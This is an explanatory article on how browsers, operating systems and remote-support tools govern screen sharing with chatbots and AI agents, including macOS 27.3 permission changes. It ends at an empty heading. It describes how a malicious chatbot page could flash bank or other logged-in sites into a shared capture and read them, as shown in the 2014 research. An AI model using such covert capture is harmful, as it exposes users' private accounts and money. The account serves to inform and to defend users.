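The draft distinguishes a window's visible display surface, which is the part on the screen, from its logical display surface, which is the whole window, including any part behind something else. The developer reference *MediaTrackSettings* gives the example of content too large for its window, whose logical surface includes the parts a user would have to scroll to reach.

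Sharing a logical surface can have "surprising results" (W3C slides, 2014) because users can't easily notice when they are exposing something they can't see. The 2026 draft therefore recommends that browsers obscure anything that isn't on the screen, unless the site has special authorization. A browser could gray out the covered part or freeze it as it looked before another window covered it.

Desktop browsers don't follow this recommendation closely. Chrome usually sends the full contents of a shared window even when another window covers it, and it keeps sending a shared tab after the user switches to another. If it stopped, a chatbot in one tab could hardly help with a different tab, since only one can be in front at a time.

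This is how the example desk looks to the chatbot page under different choices, assuming that the user moves nothing:

| On the desk | Bank's tab | Spreadsheet window | Browser window | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot page | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bank balance | Yes | No | No | No |
| Household budget | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Password manager | No | No | No | No |
| Sister's message | No | No | No | Yes |

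The notification appears only in the monitor capture because the operating system draws it separately from the spreadsheet's window. The browser window and monitor captures also show the title of the bank's tab, which may include the bank's name.

If a spreadsheet completely covers the password manager's window, a monitor capture doesn't show that window, but the picker may still list it. If the user picks it by mistake, the page will probably get a clear picture of it.

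The table would change as the user worked. If someone sharing the monitor opened a password manager to log in to something, they would share that too. Rescorla's note lists other things people had exposed by accident, including incoming messages and the names of files on the desktop.

Sound can come from a different source than the picture. A user could share the spreadsheet window along with all the computer's sound, which might include a phone call in another program. The draft forbids browsers from adding such sound without the user's active consent.

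### The operating system's permission

After the user chooses something in the picker, the operating system may also have to let the browser record it. On a Mac, Chrome can share its own tabs without the screen-recording permission, but the user must grant that permission before Chrome can capture the spreadsheet or the whole monitor. Under the draft, a browser may turn down a request because of "platform limitations," and the page gets an error if the system blocks the capture after the user has agreed.

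The Mac permission applies to the whole browser. Once Chrome has it, macOS treats the chatbot like any other site that asks Chrome for the screen, and only the browser's own prompt distinguishes between them.

Administrators can relax the browser's rules on computers they manage. One Chrome policy lets chosen sites call getDisplayMedia without a click from the user, although the picker still appears. On managed Chromebooks, another policy lets chosen web apps record all the screens with no prompt, through a separate function called getAllScreensMedia. For testing, developers can start Chrome with a setting that picks a source automatically. On a computer that belongs to an employer or a school, a page could therefore be recording the screen even if no prompt appeared.

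### Reading other sites through the picture

Sharing a browser window is riskier than it looks. The same-origin policy lets a page display another site's content but not read it. A page that can also watch the screen can read whatever it makes the browser display. Bruaroey (2016), in *Share browser windows and entire screen only with sites you trust*, compares this to giving the site a mirror. Bruaroey works on Firefox at Mozilla and is an editor of the W3C draft.

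Suppose a user shares the browser window with a malicious chatbot page to get help with an online form. The page could open the user's bank website for a fraction of a second. The browser would send the user's login cookies, and the account balance would appear in the shared video.

The user wouldn't need to have the bank open beforehand if they had closed its tab without logging out. Bruaroey adds that a site might wait until the user stepped away, which it could detect from a lack of activity or from the camera, if the user had shared that too.

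This attack is far more powerful than the timing attacks on framed pages because a single image of a 1920 by 1080 monitor contains about two million pixels, while the timing attacks read a few pixels per second at best.

*All Your Screens are Belong to Us*, a 2014 paper by Tian, Liu and colleagues, demonstrated such attacks on popular websites. Screen sharing was then an experimental feature that Chrome users had to switch on, and it always captured the whole screen.

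They considered two kinds of attacker. One runs the website that the user shares their screen with. The other views the screen through a legitimate sharing service, sends the user links, and records what appears when the user clicks them. In both cases, the user stays logged in to other sites but doesn't open or type anything private during the session. With a chatbot, a model views the screen instead of a person, and its replies can also contain links.

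Tian and colleagues used several methods:

- They put other sites' pages in frames. This exposed a user's purchases, address and payment details on Amazon, and past searches on Bing.
- Some sites refused to appear in frames, so they opened those in new windows. This exposed Gmail, Facebook messages and PayPal transactions.
- They had the page type single letters into form fields, which caused Chrome to display names and email addresses the user had entered on other sites.
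- They displayed links to various sites and read from their color which ones the user had visited. Browsers hide this difference from a page's code but not from the screen.

An attacker could make this hard to notice by showing the content very briefly, very small or almost transparent. A user who noticed and stopped sharing would be too late, because the attacker would already have the image. The attacker could not capture the user's Google search history, because Google asked for the password again before showing it.

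The attack on Wells Fargo, an American bank, could transfer money as well as read the screen. Banks put secret codes in their pages and check them when a request comes in, so that another site can't send a request in the user's name. The codes appear only in the page's source code, but at the time Chrome and Firefox allowed a page to display another site's source code in a frame. The attacker could copy the codes from the video and use them to send a transfer request from the user's own browser, which the bank would accept.

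### What browsers changed

After Tian and colleagues reported the problem, Google changed Chrome so that a frame could no longer show a page's source code. Firefox stopped this too. That blocked the attack on Wells Fargo as the researchers had carried it out, but a site could still open other sites' ordinary pages in pop-up windows and read them from the shared image of the screen. About 55 of the 100 most visited websites used the setting that keeps their pages out of other sites' frames, but it has no effect on pop-ups.

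Changes to cookies have since made the frame attack harder. When one site frames another, most browsers now withhold the framed site's usual login cookies by default or keep a separate set for the frame, so the attacker often gets a login page instead of an account balance. A site opened in a pop-up window still gets its usual cookies. Browsers normally require a click before a page can open a pop-up, but users click often on a chatbot page.

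Tian and colleagues thought the most promising defense was to share one tab at a time and blank out any content in it from other sites. Browsers have adopted the first of these measures. Sharing only the bank's tab is considerably safer than sharing the browser window, because a pop-up opened by the chatbot page doesn't appear in that tab. A tab that the chatbot page opened is an exception, because the page may be able to send that tab to a different address. W3C's *Viewport Capture* (2024) is a draft of a separate function that captures only the browser's viewport, the area where a page appears.

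Firefox relies partly on warning users not to share a browser window, or a monitor with one on it, unless they trust the site. Mozilla's help page explains that a malicious site could otherwise "browse as you," using any login information the user has entered or stored. The warning is accurate, but it appears when the user has already decided to share, so many people probably click past it.

The W3C draft strongly advises browsers to require "elevated permissions", not just a simple prompt, before a site can capture a monitor or a browser window. A browser might require a process equivalent to installing software. It could remember the result for each site, but the user would still choose what to share each time.

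The idea goes back to the 2013 discussion. Rescorla's note describes three options: the same prompt as for the camera, a prompt that grants permission only once, and an installation step like that of an app store. Jennings favored the one-time prompt and thought a good picker would solve most of the problem. Adam Barth, a browser security researcher, was among those who proposed the installation step. The argument was that a site that can see the screen has powers closer to an installed program's than users realize.

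For several years, Chrome similarly required users to install an extension before a website could capture the screen, but it dropped this requirement when it introduced getDisplayMedia in 2019. No major browser requires an installation today, so current practice largely matches what Jennings preferred.

Browsers ask for permission to share a spreadsheet and to share the browser's own window in much the same way, although sharing the browser is more dangerous. There is a reasonable case for this. Before browsers could share screens, people had to download meeting software, which usually had access to the whole computer. If an extra step drove users back to such downloads, they would give up more access than they do now.

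The spreadsheet may well contain more private information than the browser window at that moment, but it is safer to share because the chatbot page has few ways to make it display anything else. According to the draft, there are exceptions, since some operating systems let a web page send commands to other applications, for example with a link that opens a document in another program.

### How long something has to be visible

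A monitor that refreshes 60 times a second shows each picture for about 17 milliseconds. If something appears in only one of those pictures, a program that captures the screen once a second has about a one in 60 chance of catching it, assuming the timing is random. At 30 captures a second, the chance rises to about one in two, because the captures are about 33 milliseconds apart, twice as long as the picture is shown.

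More generally, if something is visible for *d* seconds and the program takes *r* images per second, the chance of catching it is

*p* = *d* × *r*, up to a maximum of 1.

Most accidental exposures last much longer than a single refresh. If a password manager is visible for a quarter of a second while the user switches windows, a chatbot that receives one image per second has a one in four chance of seeing it. A notification that stays on screen for five seconds will appear in about five images.

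A slow image rate offers little protection against a hostile page. Even with one randomly timed image per second, the page could flash the bank's website repeatedly and have a better than even chance of catching it after 42 flashes. It could also save an image at the moment it opens the bank's website instead of relying on random timing. The browser may be giving the page 30 images a second even if the page passes only one of them to the model.

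### Which chatbots accept a shared screen in the browser

Few of the best-known chatbots offer screen sharing on their own websites. The clearest example is Google AI Studio, a site for trying out Gemini models. Its "Stream" option uses the Live API, Google's service for real-time conversations, according to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*. TestingCatalog's *xAI tests screen sharing on voice mode for Grok web* mentions that AI Studio has screen sharing, which the ChatGPT and Gemini websites lacked at the time.

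ChatGPT's website still doesn't support screen sharing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* says that the newer voice mode, Live, doesn't support it anywhere. Paying users can share a screen in the older Advanced mode, but only in the iPhone and Android apps. Google's *Talk naturally with Gemini Live* also describes screen sharing for the mobile app, which always shares the full screen. xAI's chatbot Grok added screen sharing to its iPhone and Android apps in June 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Web Jun 12, 04:47 UTC* (2026).

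Phone apps are ahead of the web in screen sharing, perhaps partly because mobile browsers have been slow to support getDisplayMedia. When Beaufort wrote in 2022, Chromium offered it only on desktop computers. An installed phone app can request screen access directly from the operating system.

Microsoft's Copilot Vision feature offers screen sharing in the Copilot app and the Edge browser. On a computer, the user can share the screen, an app or a web page. Windows Report's *Microsoft Edge tests moving Copilot Vision to Copilot on the web* describes an experiment in a test version of Edge that runs the feature from the Copilot website. According to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, which reposts a notice from Microsoft, the version for businesses was to get live desktop sharing in voice sessions in June and July 2026. The feature would be on by default, though administrators could control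 it.

During a live screen share, the model may receive a series of still images rather than continuous video. Google Cloud's *Send audio and video streams* describes how a client captures a picture, converts it to a JPEG and sends it to the Live API. Google's *Limits and specs* gives the rate as one image per second, which Google considers unsuitable for fast-changing video such as sports. By default, a session with both video and sound lasts about two minutes, although developers can extend it by having the server compress earlier material.

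Google recommends images of 768 by 768 pixels. If a client shrank the image of a 1920 by 1080 monitor to fit, it would become 768 by 432, and letters 15 pixels tall would shrink to 6, which may be too small to read. If the user shared a window covering half the screen instead, the same letters would be almost 11 pixels tall. Sharing only the spreadsheet can therefore give the model a clearer view of the budget as well as hide the notification.

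The browser's indicator shows that a page is receiving video, but not what the page does with it. When TestingCatalog looked at screen sharing on Grok's website, the button was there but the model didn't yet process the video. A user could have shared a monitor with a chatbot that couldn't see it, which the random-word test would have revealed.

Other controls can stop less than a user expects. Muting the microphone in Gemini Live doesn't stop the screen share, according to Google's help page. Ending a share stops new images but doesn't erase earlier ones. OpenAI keeps video clips from Advanced voice conversations for 30 days, and Microsoft may keep data from a Copilot Vision session for up to 47 hours.

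Sharing the screen doesn't give the chatbot control of the mouse or keyboard. The video track that getDisplayMedia returns carries pictures to the page, and the page can't send clicks or keystrokes back through it. Chrome's developers have designed an addition that lets a page scroll and zoom a shared tab with the user's permission, but it doesn't let the page click or type there.

Copilot Vision has the same limitation, even though it can run as an installed app. It can highlight something on the screen to show the user where to look, but Microsoft says it "will not take actions on your PC for you." If a chatbot finds that a household budget still uses last year's rent, the user has to correct the figure.

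## Installed programs and operating-system permissions

A chatbot's desktop app can look exactly like its website, but it runs outside the browser's sandbox. It runs as an ordinary process under the user's account, so by default it can do most of what the user can do, such as open files, start other programs and connect to servers. The operating system restricts access to whatever its developers consider sensitive.

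Whether an installed program needs separate permission to see the screen depends on the operating system. On a Mac, the user has to grant a chatbot that permission after installing it. On Windows, an ordinary desktop program can capture the screen as soon as it starts. Linux can work either way, depending on the software that draws the desktop.

### Three permissions on a Mac

macOS controls access in layers, which The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) describes. File permissions record what each account may do with each file. Security rules and privacy settings come on top of these and can only restrict access further. A program with every privacy permission still can't open a file that the file permissions close to it.

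Apps ask for privacy permissions the first time they need them, according to Apple's *Control what you share on Mac*. A newly installed chatbot can therefore hold a conversation without any of these permissions. It would need screen recording, accessibility or Full Disk Access to find out much about the rest of the example desk.

The screen-recording permission lets a program read what other programs show on the screen. It also covers the computer's sound, as the title of Apple's *Control access to screen and system audio recording on Mac* indicates. Without the permission, a program that tries to capture the screen gets little more than the desktop background and its own windows. EaseUS's *How to Allow Screen Recording on Mac* describes this happening to users of the remote-support tool TeamViewer. Whenever it is running, a program that has the permission can capture any window or monitor.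 It can usually capture the full contents of a covered window too, such as the password manager behind the spreadsheet on the example desk.

Since 2023, macOS has also let a program capture a single window without this permission, through a picker much like the browser's. In 2024, Apple started warning people about programs that don't use the picker. Tom's Guide's *macOS Sequoia just made screen recording a lot easier* quotes a monthly prompt about an app that wants to "bypass the system private window picker." An earlier test version of macOS repeated its prompt every week and after every restart. Gruber (2024), in *MacOS 15 Sequoia Adds Weekly — That’s Right, Weekly — Nagging Permission Prompts*, thought Apple was protecting itself to the detriment of its users.

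The accessibility permission lets a program read and operate other programs' controls. Apple made it for assistive software such as screen readers, but utilities that rearrange windows need it too. It works through the accessibility tree, a structured description of each program's windows and controls. A spreadsheet's tree might contain a window, a table inside it, and a cell with the value 1,900. A program with the permission can read that value as text, select the cell and type a different number. According to Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*, users who grant this permission also give the program access to their contacts, calendar and other information.

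Full Disk Access covers stored files, whether or not they appear on the screen. These include data belonging to Mail, Messages and Safari, as well as Time Machine backups and some administrative settings (Shivam, *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, 2026). Only the user can turn on this permission, in System Settings. An app that has it can change, delete and export data as well as read it, according to Apple support pages cited in Mynavi News' *Apple、フルディスクアクセスなどMacの権限設定を細分化 AIエージェント普及で* (2026). Apple's list of covered data includes data from other user accounts, though file permissions would normally stop an ordinary program from opening much of it.

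On the example desk, each permission would give a chatbot's Mac app roughly the following:

| On the desk | Screen recording | Accessibility | Full Disk Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank balance in the hidden tab | Only once the tab is in front | Yes, after switching tabs | No, but perhaps the browsing history |
| Household budget | The visible cells | Cell contents as text | The whole file |
| Password manager | Its window, even when covered | Its labels and any readable text | The vault file, normally encrypted |
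| Sister's message | The line in the notification | The same line as text | The whole conversation, if stored on the Mac |

Opening the budget file may not require Full Disk Access. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* explains that, since 2019, apps have needed the user's consent to open files in the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, in iCloud Drive and on network drives. The user can grant access to these locations one at a time, and Apple's *Control access to files and folders on Mac* describes how to review these permissions. A file in a folder the user created elsewhere in their home folder may not have this protection.

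Before macOS 27, the system prompted the user when an app tried to open files that another developer's app keeps for itself. Since macOS 27, it blocks this by default, and the user has to allow the access in Settings, according to the release notes quoted in The Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026).

A program can also receive permissions it never requested. When a user runs a command-line agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, in Terminal on a Mac, macOS generally treats Terminal as the program responsible for what the agent does. If the user gave Terminal Full Disk Access years ago for another purpose, the agent gets it too.

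### Whether the accessibility permission records the screen

In August 2026, Apple renamed the accessibility permission "Device Control and Data Access" in the fifth beta of macOS 27. On a forum for people who manage companies' Macs, dmccluskey (2026) complained in *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5 device control* that the change came with prompts administrators couldn't control.

The permission's name is vague, and Apple's explanation of it has caused an argument. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes a 9to5Mac report that, in macOS 27.2, Apple's list of what an app with the permission can do includes "record your screen." If that is literally true, a chatbot with this permission wouldn't need the screen-recording permission.

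*macOS 27.3: Apples neue Warnhinweise führen in die Irre*, an article on the German site ifun.de, summarizes the developer Wojciech Kulik's objection that Apple's warnings mix the access a user grants with what an attacker might manage to do with it. The permission doesn't by itself allow screen recording, open protected files or capture what someone types into a protected password field.

Kulik appears to be right about direct access. OpenAI tells Mac users that ChatGPT needs both the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions before it can operate their apps, and there would be no reason to request both if one included the other. Apple also has a separate setting for screen recording.

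But Apple's warning has some basis. A program that can press any key can press the shortcut for the Mac's screenshot tool, which saves a picture to the desktop. The program then needs only a way to read that file. Apple's security guide similarly explains that accessibility and automation require consent because they could otherwise get around other protections. A chatbot may not need a picture, since it can switch to the bank's tab and read the balance as text.

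### What macOS 27.3 changes

In October 2026, Apple promised stricter controls on Full Disk Access because of the risks from AI agents, and on November 16 it released them in the second beta of macOS 27.3. The same beta splits Device Control and Data Access into two settings, "Accessibility" for assistive technology and "System & App Protection Override" for programs that control other apps or automate tasks.

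The override setting lets the user choose which apps a program may control. Hackett's article gives the example of allowing Mail but not Messages. On the example desk, the user could give a chatbot access to the spreadsheet but not the password manager. According to Mynavi News, the user can also choose, for each app, whether to grant permanent access or be prompted every time.

A menu bar indicator appears whenever one app is controlling another through the override. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* reports that some testers complained they couldn't dismiss it. One called it "super annoying" for apps they had already approved, such as window managers. A permanent indicator is probably of little use for a window manager, but it could show that a chatbot is still working after the user has stopped paying attention.

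Full Disk Access remains available, but turning it on takes more effort. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes the steps in the second beta:

1. The user clicks a plus button and finds the app on the disk.
2. macOS offers "Choose Folders" as the default, so the user has to click "Bypass System Protections" instead.
3. The user clicks a red OK button for each type of data that the app could reach.
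4. The "Turn On Full Disk Access" button becomes available, and the user clicks it.
5. The user enters their password and clicks "Modify Settings."

Before this, when an app tried to open a protected file, macOS blocked the attempt but added the app to the Full Disk Access list with its switch off. The developer then only had to persuade the user to turn on the switch, as International Business Times UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* explains.

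Tsai, who develops Mac software, objected that apps still had no way to tell macOS which folders they needed. An app could only display instructions and leave the user to choose the right folders. Tsai also wanted a read-only option, so that a program could search files without being able to damage them. Kulik complained that the override setting took nine clicks to grant, and that App Store apps, which have much less ability to control other programs, get the same warnings as apps from elsewhere.

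The developers quoted in another ifun.de article, *macOS 27.3: Entwickler kritisieren Apples neue Zugriffsabfragen*, think Apple should offer narrower permissions instead of more warnings. For example, a program that only reads the titles of other windows may need permission to record the whole screen. This is a good criticism, because a more frightening prompt may stop some people from installing the program, but anyone who accepts it still grants the same access.

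Apple partly addressed the problem in the third beta of macOS 27.3 with Private Folders, a feature that lets an app request particular sensitive folders rather than Full Disk Access, according to Pandey (2026) in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*. The prompts show how many emails or messages the app could reach, as Levytam (2026) reports in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access to Specific*. A count is easier to judge than a general warning about personal data.

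The third beta also made the plus button show apps that had recently requested access, and it removed some hidden switches that let testers turn off the new protections, according to TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*. As of December 6, 2026, macOS 27.3 was still in beta, with a public release expected that month, so its details may change. Most Mac users still have the single Device Control and Data Access setting or an older version of it.

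Updating to macOS 27.3 won't revoke any permissions that users have already granted, so a chatbot that received Full Disk Access in the spring will still have it. International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* points out that users will have to review those permissions themselves.

Employers could once grant the accessibility permission on the Macs they managed without asking the user. macOS 27 removes this ability from the older kind of management profile, as an Apple support engineer confirmed in *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, written by a developer, reports that the replacement shows the user a prompt with "Allow" already selected, which the user may decline.

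The list in Settings isn't entirely reliable. In The Eclectic Light Company's *Why you can’t trust Privacy & Security* (2026), a demonstration app could read a protected folder although Settings showed that it had no access. Tsai reports that customers have added an app to the Full Disk Access list and then not found it there. If it matters whether a chatbot can see a window, the random-word test is a useful second check.

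### Windows

Windows has no equivalent of the Mac's screen-recording permission for ordinary desktop programs. A program can copy the screen using functions that date from early versions of Windows, without showing a prompt or any other sign on the screen. It can also read other programs' controls through UI Automation, which serves much the same purpose as the Mac's accessibility tree. It can record what the user types into other programs by using global hooks, which Chromium's sandbox denies to web pages.

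On the example desk, a chatbot's Windows app could therefore capture the budget, the notification and probably the password manager without asking. The company decides what the app actually captures, and to find out, users mostly have to rely on the company's description or on researchers who examine the program.

Windows places some limits on what programs can see and control. A program can exclude its own windows from screen captures, and some password managers do this. The login screen and the usual prompts for administrator approval appear on a separate desktop that ordinary programs can't see. A program without administrator rights also can't normally send clicks or keystrokes to one that has them.

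In 2018, Microsoft introduced a newer interface, Windows.Graphics.Capture, which includes a picker for choosing what to capture and draws a colored border around it. But desktop programs can skip the picker, and on Windows 11 they can request permission to remove the border.

Windows 11 also has a privacy switch for this interface, but it hasn't always been reliable. Salman (2026), in *Inconsistent "Screenshots and screen recording" privacy permissions for Signed MSIX*, asked on Microsoft's support forum why the switch was off by default for some users of a company's app and turned off after updates for others. The app used MSIX, a package format that gives a program an identity Windows can track. An AI-generated reply named a policy that lets administrators always allow or always block particular packaged apps.

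The switch is much weaker than the Mac's similar-looking screen-recording permission, because it doesn't restrict desktop programs that use the older capture functions. Even if every switch on that page is off, a program may still be able to capture the screen.

*Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026), published in February, describes Microsoft's plan for Windows to request permission from users more often. The prompts would resemble those on a phone and appear when an app tries to use files, the camera or the microphone, or to install other software. Users would be able to review and reverse their choices.

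The announcement gives no dates, and its examples don't include the screen, though they aren't a complete list. Microsoft said it would begin by showing users and administrators what apps and agents were doing, and that well-behaved existing apps would continue to work. In October, Shivam described a separate Microsoft project, still in development, to give AI agents their own accounts with limited permissions. Unless Windows displays a prompt for screen capture, the safest assumption is that an installed desktop program can capture the screen without one.

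For now, the permission prompts that a Windows user sees often come from the program itself. OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers, offers three permission profiles during setup on Windows. Even the most restrictive, "Read-only," lets the agent see the screen, according to Shivam, though the user can change individual permissions and set screen capture to ask every time. These settings restrict only the program that provides them, so they wouldn't stop a different program or a version of the same one that an attacker had modified.

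### Linux and phones

Many Linux computers have used a display system called X11, which dates from 1987. Its designers assumed that programs on a user's desktop didn't need protection from each other. Any program connected to the display can normally copy the whole screen and record keystrokes meant for other windows, so a chatbot's app would have about as much access under X11 as on Windows.

Wayland, the newer system that most major Linux desktops now use, gives each program only its own windows and the input meant for them. To capture anything else, a program usually goes through a portal, a service that shows the desktop's own picker and passes on video of whatever the user chooses, much as getDisplayMedia does for a web page. Browsers on Wayland use the same portal when a page requests screen sharing. Unlike getDisplayMedia, the portal can let a program reuse an earlier choice without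 asking again, if the user agrees.

Some smaller Wayland desktops let any program capture the screen without a prompt. Older programs written for X11 can run on Wayland through a compatibility layer, where they can often see each other's windows. Wayland does not protect files, so unless the user installed the chatbot in a sandboxed format such as Flatpak, it can probably open the household budget directly.

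This table shows what an ordinary, unsandboxed program can typically do on each system before the user has granted it anything:

| | macOS | Windows | Linux with X11 | Linux with Wayland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture other windows | No | Yes | Yes | Usually no |
| Read other programs' controls | No | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Record typing in other programs | No | Yes | Yes | Usually no |
| Open files in Documents | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

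Phones are stricter than any of these. Each app runs in its own sandbox, so installing a chatbot gives it no view of other apps. On an iPhone, the user must start a screen broadcast through a system control, and an indicator stays visible while it runs. Android asks for consent before each capture session, and recent versions let the user share a single app instead of the whole screen. An Android app can also blank its own window in captures, as many banking apps do. The biggest exception is Android's accessibility service, which can read and operate other apps once the user turns it on. Apple doesn't offer other companies' iPhone apps anything comparable.

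### Similar icons, different access

A chatbot with a desktop icon may still be a web page. Chrome and Edge can install a website as an app, with its own icon and a window that has no address bar. The page stays in the browser's sandbox, so the chatbot still can't see a spreadsheet on the computer unless the user shares it.

Some desktop chatbots look almost identical to a chatbot in a browser tab but are ordinary programs. Their developers package web pages with a copy of Chromium, often using a framework called Electron. The pages may run in a sandbox, but the program also has a main process, which has the same rights as any other installed program and can pass the pages whatever it collects.

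A chatbot's Mac app needs no special permissions to find out which programs are running and which one is in front. It might therefore mention a spreadsheet program by name without having seen the contents of the spreadsheet.

A screenshot button on a web page opens the browser's picker, while one in a Mac app may open the macOS picker or require the screen-recording permission. Once an app has that permission, macOS doesn't check whether the user clicked anything before each capture, so an app that promises to take screenshots only on request could also take them at any other time.

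The Appshots feature in ChatGPT's Mac app attaches a screenshot of a window to the chat, along with any text that the window's program makes available. To use it, the user brings the window to the front and presses both Command keys. OpenAI suggests using Appshots for things that are easier to show than describe, such as an error message or a spreadsheet.

If the user takes an Appshot of the household budget, ChatGPT gets the spreadsheet window but not the bank's tab or the notification. Depending on what the spreadsheet program provides, the text might also include rows below the visible part of the window, so shrinking the window isn't a reliable way to hide them.

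ChatGPT's Mac app also has a feature called Computer History, which collects activity over time from apps and websites the user selects, so that ChatGPT can, for example, find a document the user was working on the day before. It is off by default, and the user can pause it. ChatGPT's settings also have a list of the desktop apps it may operate. OpenAI's software enforces that list, whereas macOS 27.3 would let the user set a similar limit that the operating system enforces. A bug in ChatGPT's app could let it operate apps that aren't on its list, but it would need a flaw in macOS, or some other permission, to get past the macOS limit.

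## Remote-support and meeting software

A remote-support tool lets someone elsewhere see a computer's screen and often control it. The helper might be a relative or someone from the user's employer or a software company. Meeting software such as Zoom and Microsoft Teams mainly shares pictures and sound, but some programs also offer remote control. Most of these tools are installed programs, so they depend on the operating system's permissions rather than the browser's picker.

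### How a support session works

Quick Assist comes with Windows 11. Microsoft calls the person giving help the helper and the person receiving it the sharer. According to Microsoft's *Use Quick Assist to help users*, a session starts like this:

1. The helper signs in and clicks "Help someone," and Quick Assist displays a code that soon expires.
2. The helper gives the sharer the code by phone or in a message.
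3. The sharer opens Quick Assist and enters the code, which connects both computers to the same session.
4. The sharer clicks "Allow," and the helper can see the screen.
5. If the helper clicks "Request control," the sharer gets a second prompt and can allow or deny it.

The code only matches two computers, so it doesn't prove that the helper is honest. The sharer sees only the helper's first name and last initial. Remote Help, a paid Microsoft tool for organizations, instead requires both people to sign in with accounts from the same organization, and each sees the other's full name and job title, according to Microsoft.

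Once the session starts, the sharer's program captures the screen repeatedly and compresses the images. Without compression, a 1920 by 1080 screen at 30 images a second would need about 1.5 gigabits per second, more than most home connections can send. But most of a desktop stays the same from one moment to the next, so remote-support programs can send mainly the parts that change. If the sharer types a number into a spreadsheet cell of 100 by 20 pixels, about a thousandth of the screen changes.

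Quick Assist encrypts the picture and sends it to the helper through a Microsoft relay server. The helper's clicks and keystrokes come back the same way. Programs of this kind typically send a click as a position in the picture. If the helper sees the screen at half size and clicks 700 pixels from the left and 300 from the top, the sharer's program converts that to 1,400 and 600. It then uses the operating system to produce a click there, and the application there responds as it would to the sharer's own mouse.

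A web page can capture the screen with getDisplayMedia, but this gives it no way to send a helper's mouse and keyboard input back to the computer. For example, someone who shares their screen from the Remote Help web app can let the helper view it but not control it.

### Viewing, controlling and connecting unattended

On the example desk, a helper who can only view the screen sees the same things as a web page that captures the whole monitor. The bank balance and the password manager stay hidden unless the user brings them to the front.

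A helper with full control doesn't have to wait for that. They can click on the bank's tab, move the spreadsheet aside or open other files. Microsoft says a Quick Assist helper has the same permissions on the computer as the sharer, except that the sharer has to answer some prompts for administrator approval.

Unattended access lets the helper connect when nobody is at the computer. Remote Help began offering this on Windows in August 2026. Microsoft's *Remote Help on Windows 11* describes how the helper signs in with their own account and works in a separate Windows session, while the user's session stays locked with its programs still open. If someone is using the computer, they get a prompt and can refuse, but the helper's session starts if they don't respond within 30 seconds. The user then sees only the lock screen, though they can sign back in to regain control. A session can last up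 to 12 hours.

Unattended access in Microsoft Intune Remote Help works only on computers that an organization owns and manages. Petri's *Microsoft Intune Remote Help Can Now Access Unattended Windows PCs* cites shared workstations and after-hours maintenance as reasons for it.

This is roughly what each kind of access would give the helper:

| On the desk | View only | Full control | Unattended Remote Help |
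|---|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | If the user opens the tab | Yes, after switching tabs | No |
| Household budget | The visible cells | The whole file | Only if the helper's account can open the file |
| Password manager | If the user uncovers it | Its contents, if unlocked | No |
| Sister's message | The notification | Perhaps the whole conversation | No |

The last column doesn't apply to every tool. TeamViewer and Chrome Remote Desktop, for example, can connect a remote helper to the user's own desktop. If the user left it unlocked, the helper has all the access listed in the full-control column.

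Ending a session stops the helper from seeing the screen and controlling the computer, but it doesn't undo what happened during the session. The helper may have kept screenshots or written down a password, and any program they installed is still there. Unattended access is meant to last, so a relative who set it up years ago may still be able to connect.

Session records may not help much afterwards. Quick Assist creates no log on either computer, and Microsoft deletes its own data about the session within three days. For Remote Help, Microsoft keeps a 30-day record of who helped whom. It doesn't store screen recordings from either tool.

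### Why the helper's screen can go black

When a program needs administrator rights, Windows prompts the user for approval. By default, this prompt appears on a separate desktop, the secure desktop. Microsoft's *User Account Control* explains that only trusted processes running as SYSTEM, a highly privileged Windows account, can run there. A support tool that captures only the user's desktop therefore misses the prompt, and the helper may see a black or frozen picture until the user responds.

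The secure desktop exists mainly to protect the user from malicious programs on the computer. On the ordinary desktop, such a program could hide the real mouse pointer and draw a false one some distance away, so the user would click "Allow" while aiming at something else.

The protection is a problem when only the helper knows the administrator password. Windows has a policy that lets certain trusted accessibility programs move the prompt to the ordinary desktop, where the helper can fill it in. An older tool, Windows Remote Assistance, has a checkbox that is meant to let the helper answer these prompts. But Microsoft acknowledges that selecting it triggers an administrator prompt on the secure desktop, which an ordinary user can't approve.

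Sources disagree about which tools can get around this. Devicie's *How to Remotely Assist End Users on Intune Managed Devices* says that Remote Help can and that Quick Assist and Teams can't. But Dela Cruz (2025), in *Quick assist admin prompt doesn't appear from assisting user(black screen)*, reports fixing the black screen in Quick Assist by changing how Windows handles prompts for accessibility programs, after turning off the secure desktop wasn't enough. A TeamViewer user reports the same blackout even after disabling the prompts entirely (*UAC secure desktop lockout persists on domain joined PCs*, 2026). The result probably depends on the tool, its version and several Windows settings.

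### Remote control in meetings

Sharing a screen in a meeting normally gives the other participants only a picture, though dozens of people may see it instead of one helper. In Zoom's installed app, a participant can request control of the shared screen, or the person sharing can offer it. A Zoom employee, replying to waynehazle (2022) in *Mac User*, said that this control includes using the mouse and keyboard and copying text from the other person's screen.

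According to Emory University's *Remote Control*, the person sharing their screen can regain control of the mouse by clicking anywhere, but the other participant can take it back with a click until the sharing stops.

Teams has a similar feature. Administrators can turn it off, and a separate setting covers participants from outside the organization, according to Microsoft's *Manage who can present and request control in Teams meetings and webinars*.

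On a Mac, Zoom's remote control works only if the app has the accessibility permission. The security company Trail of Bits blocks that permission on its employees' computers, and ordinary video calls still work. According to its *Mitigating ELUSIVE COMET Zoom remote control attacks* (2025), the company mostly uses Google Meet instead of Zoom because Meet runs in the browser, where the sandbox limits what it can reach.

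### When the helper is a criminal

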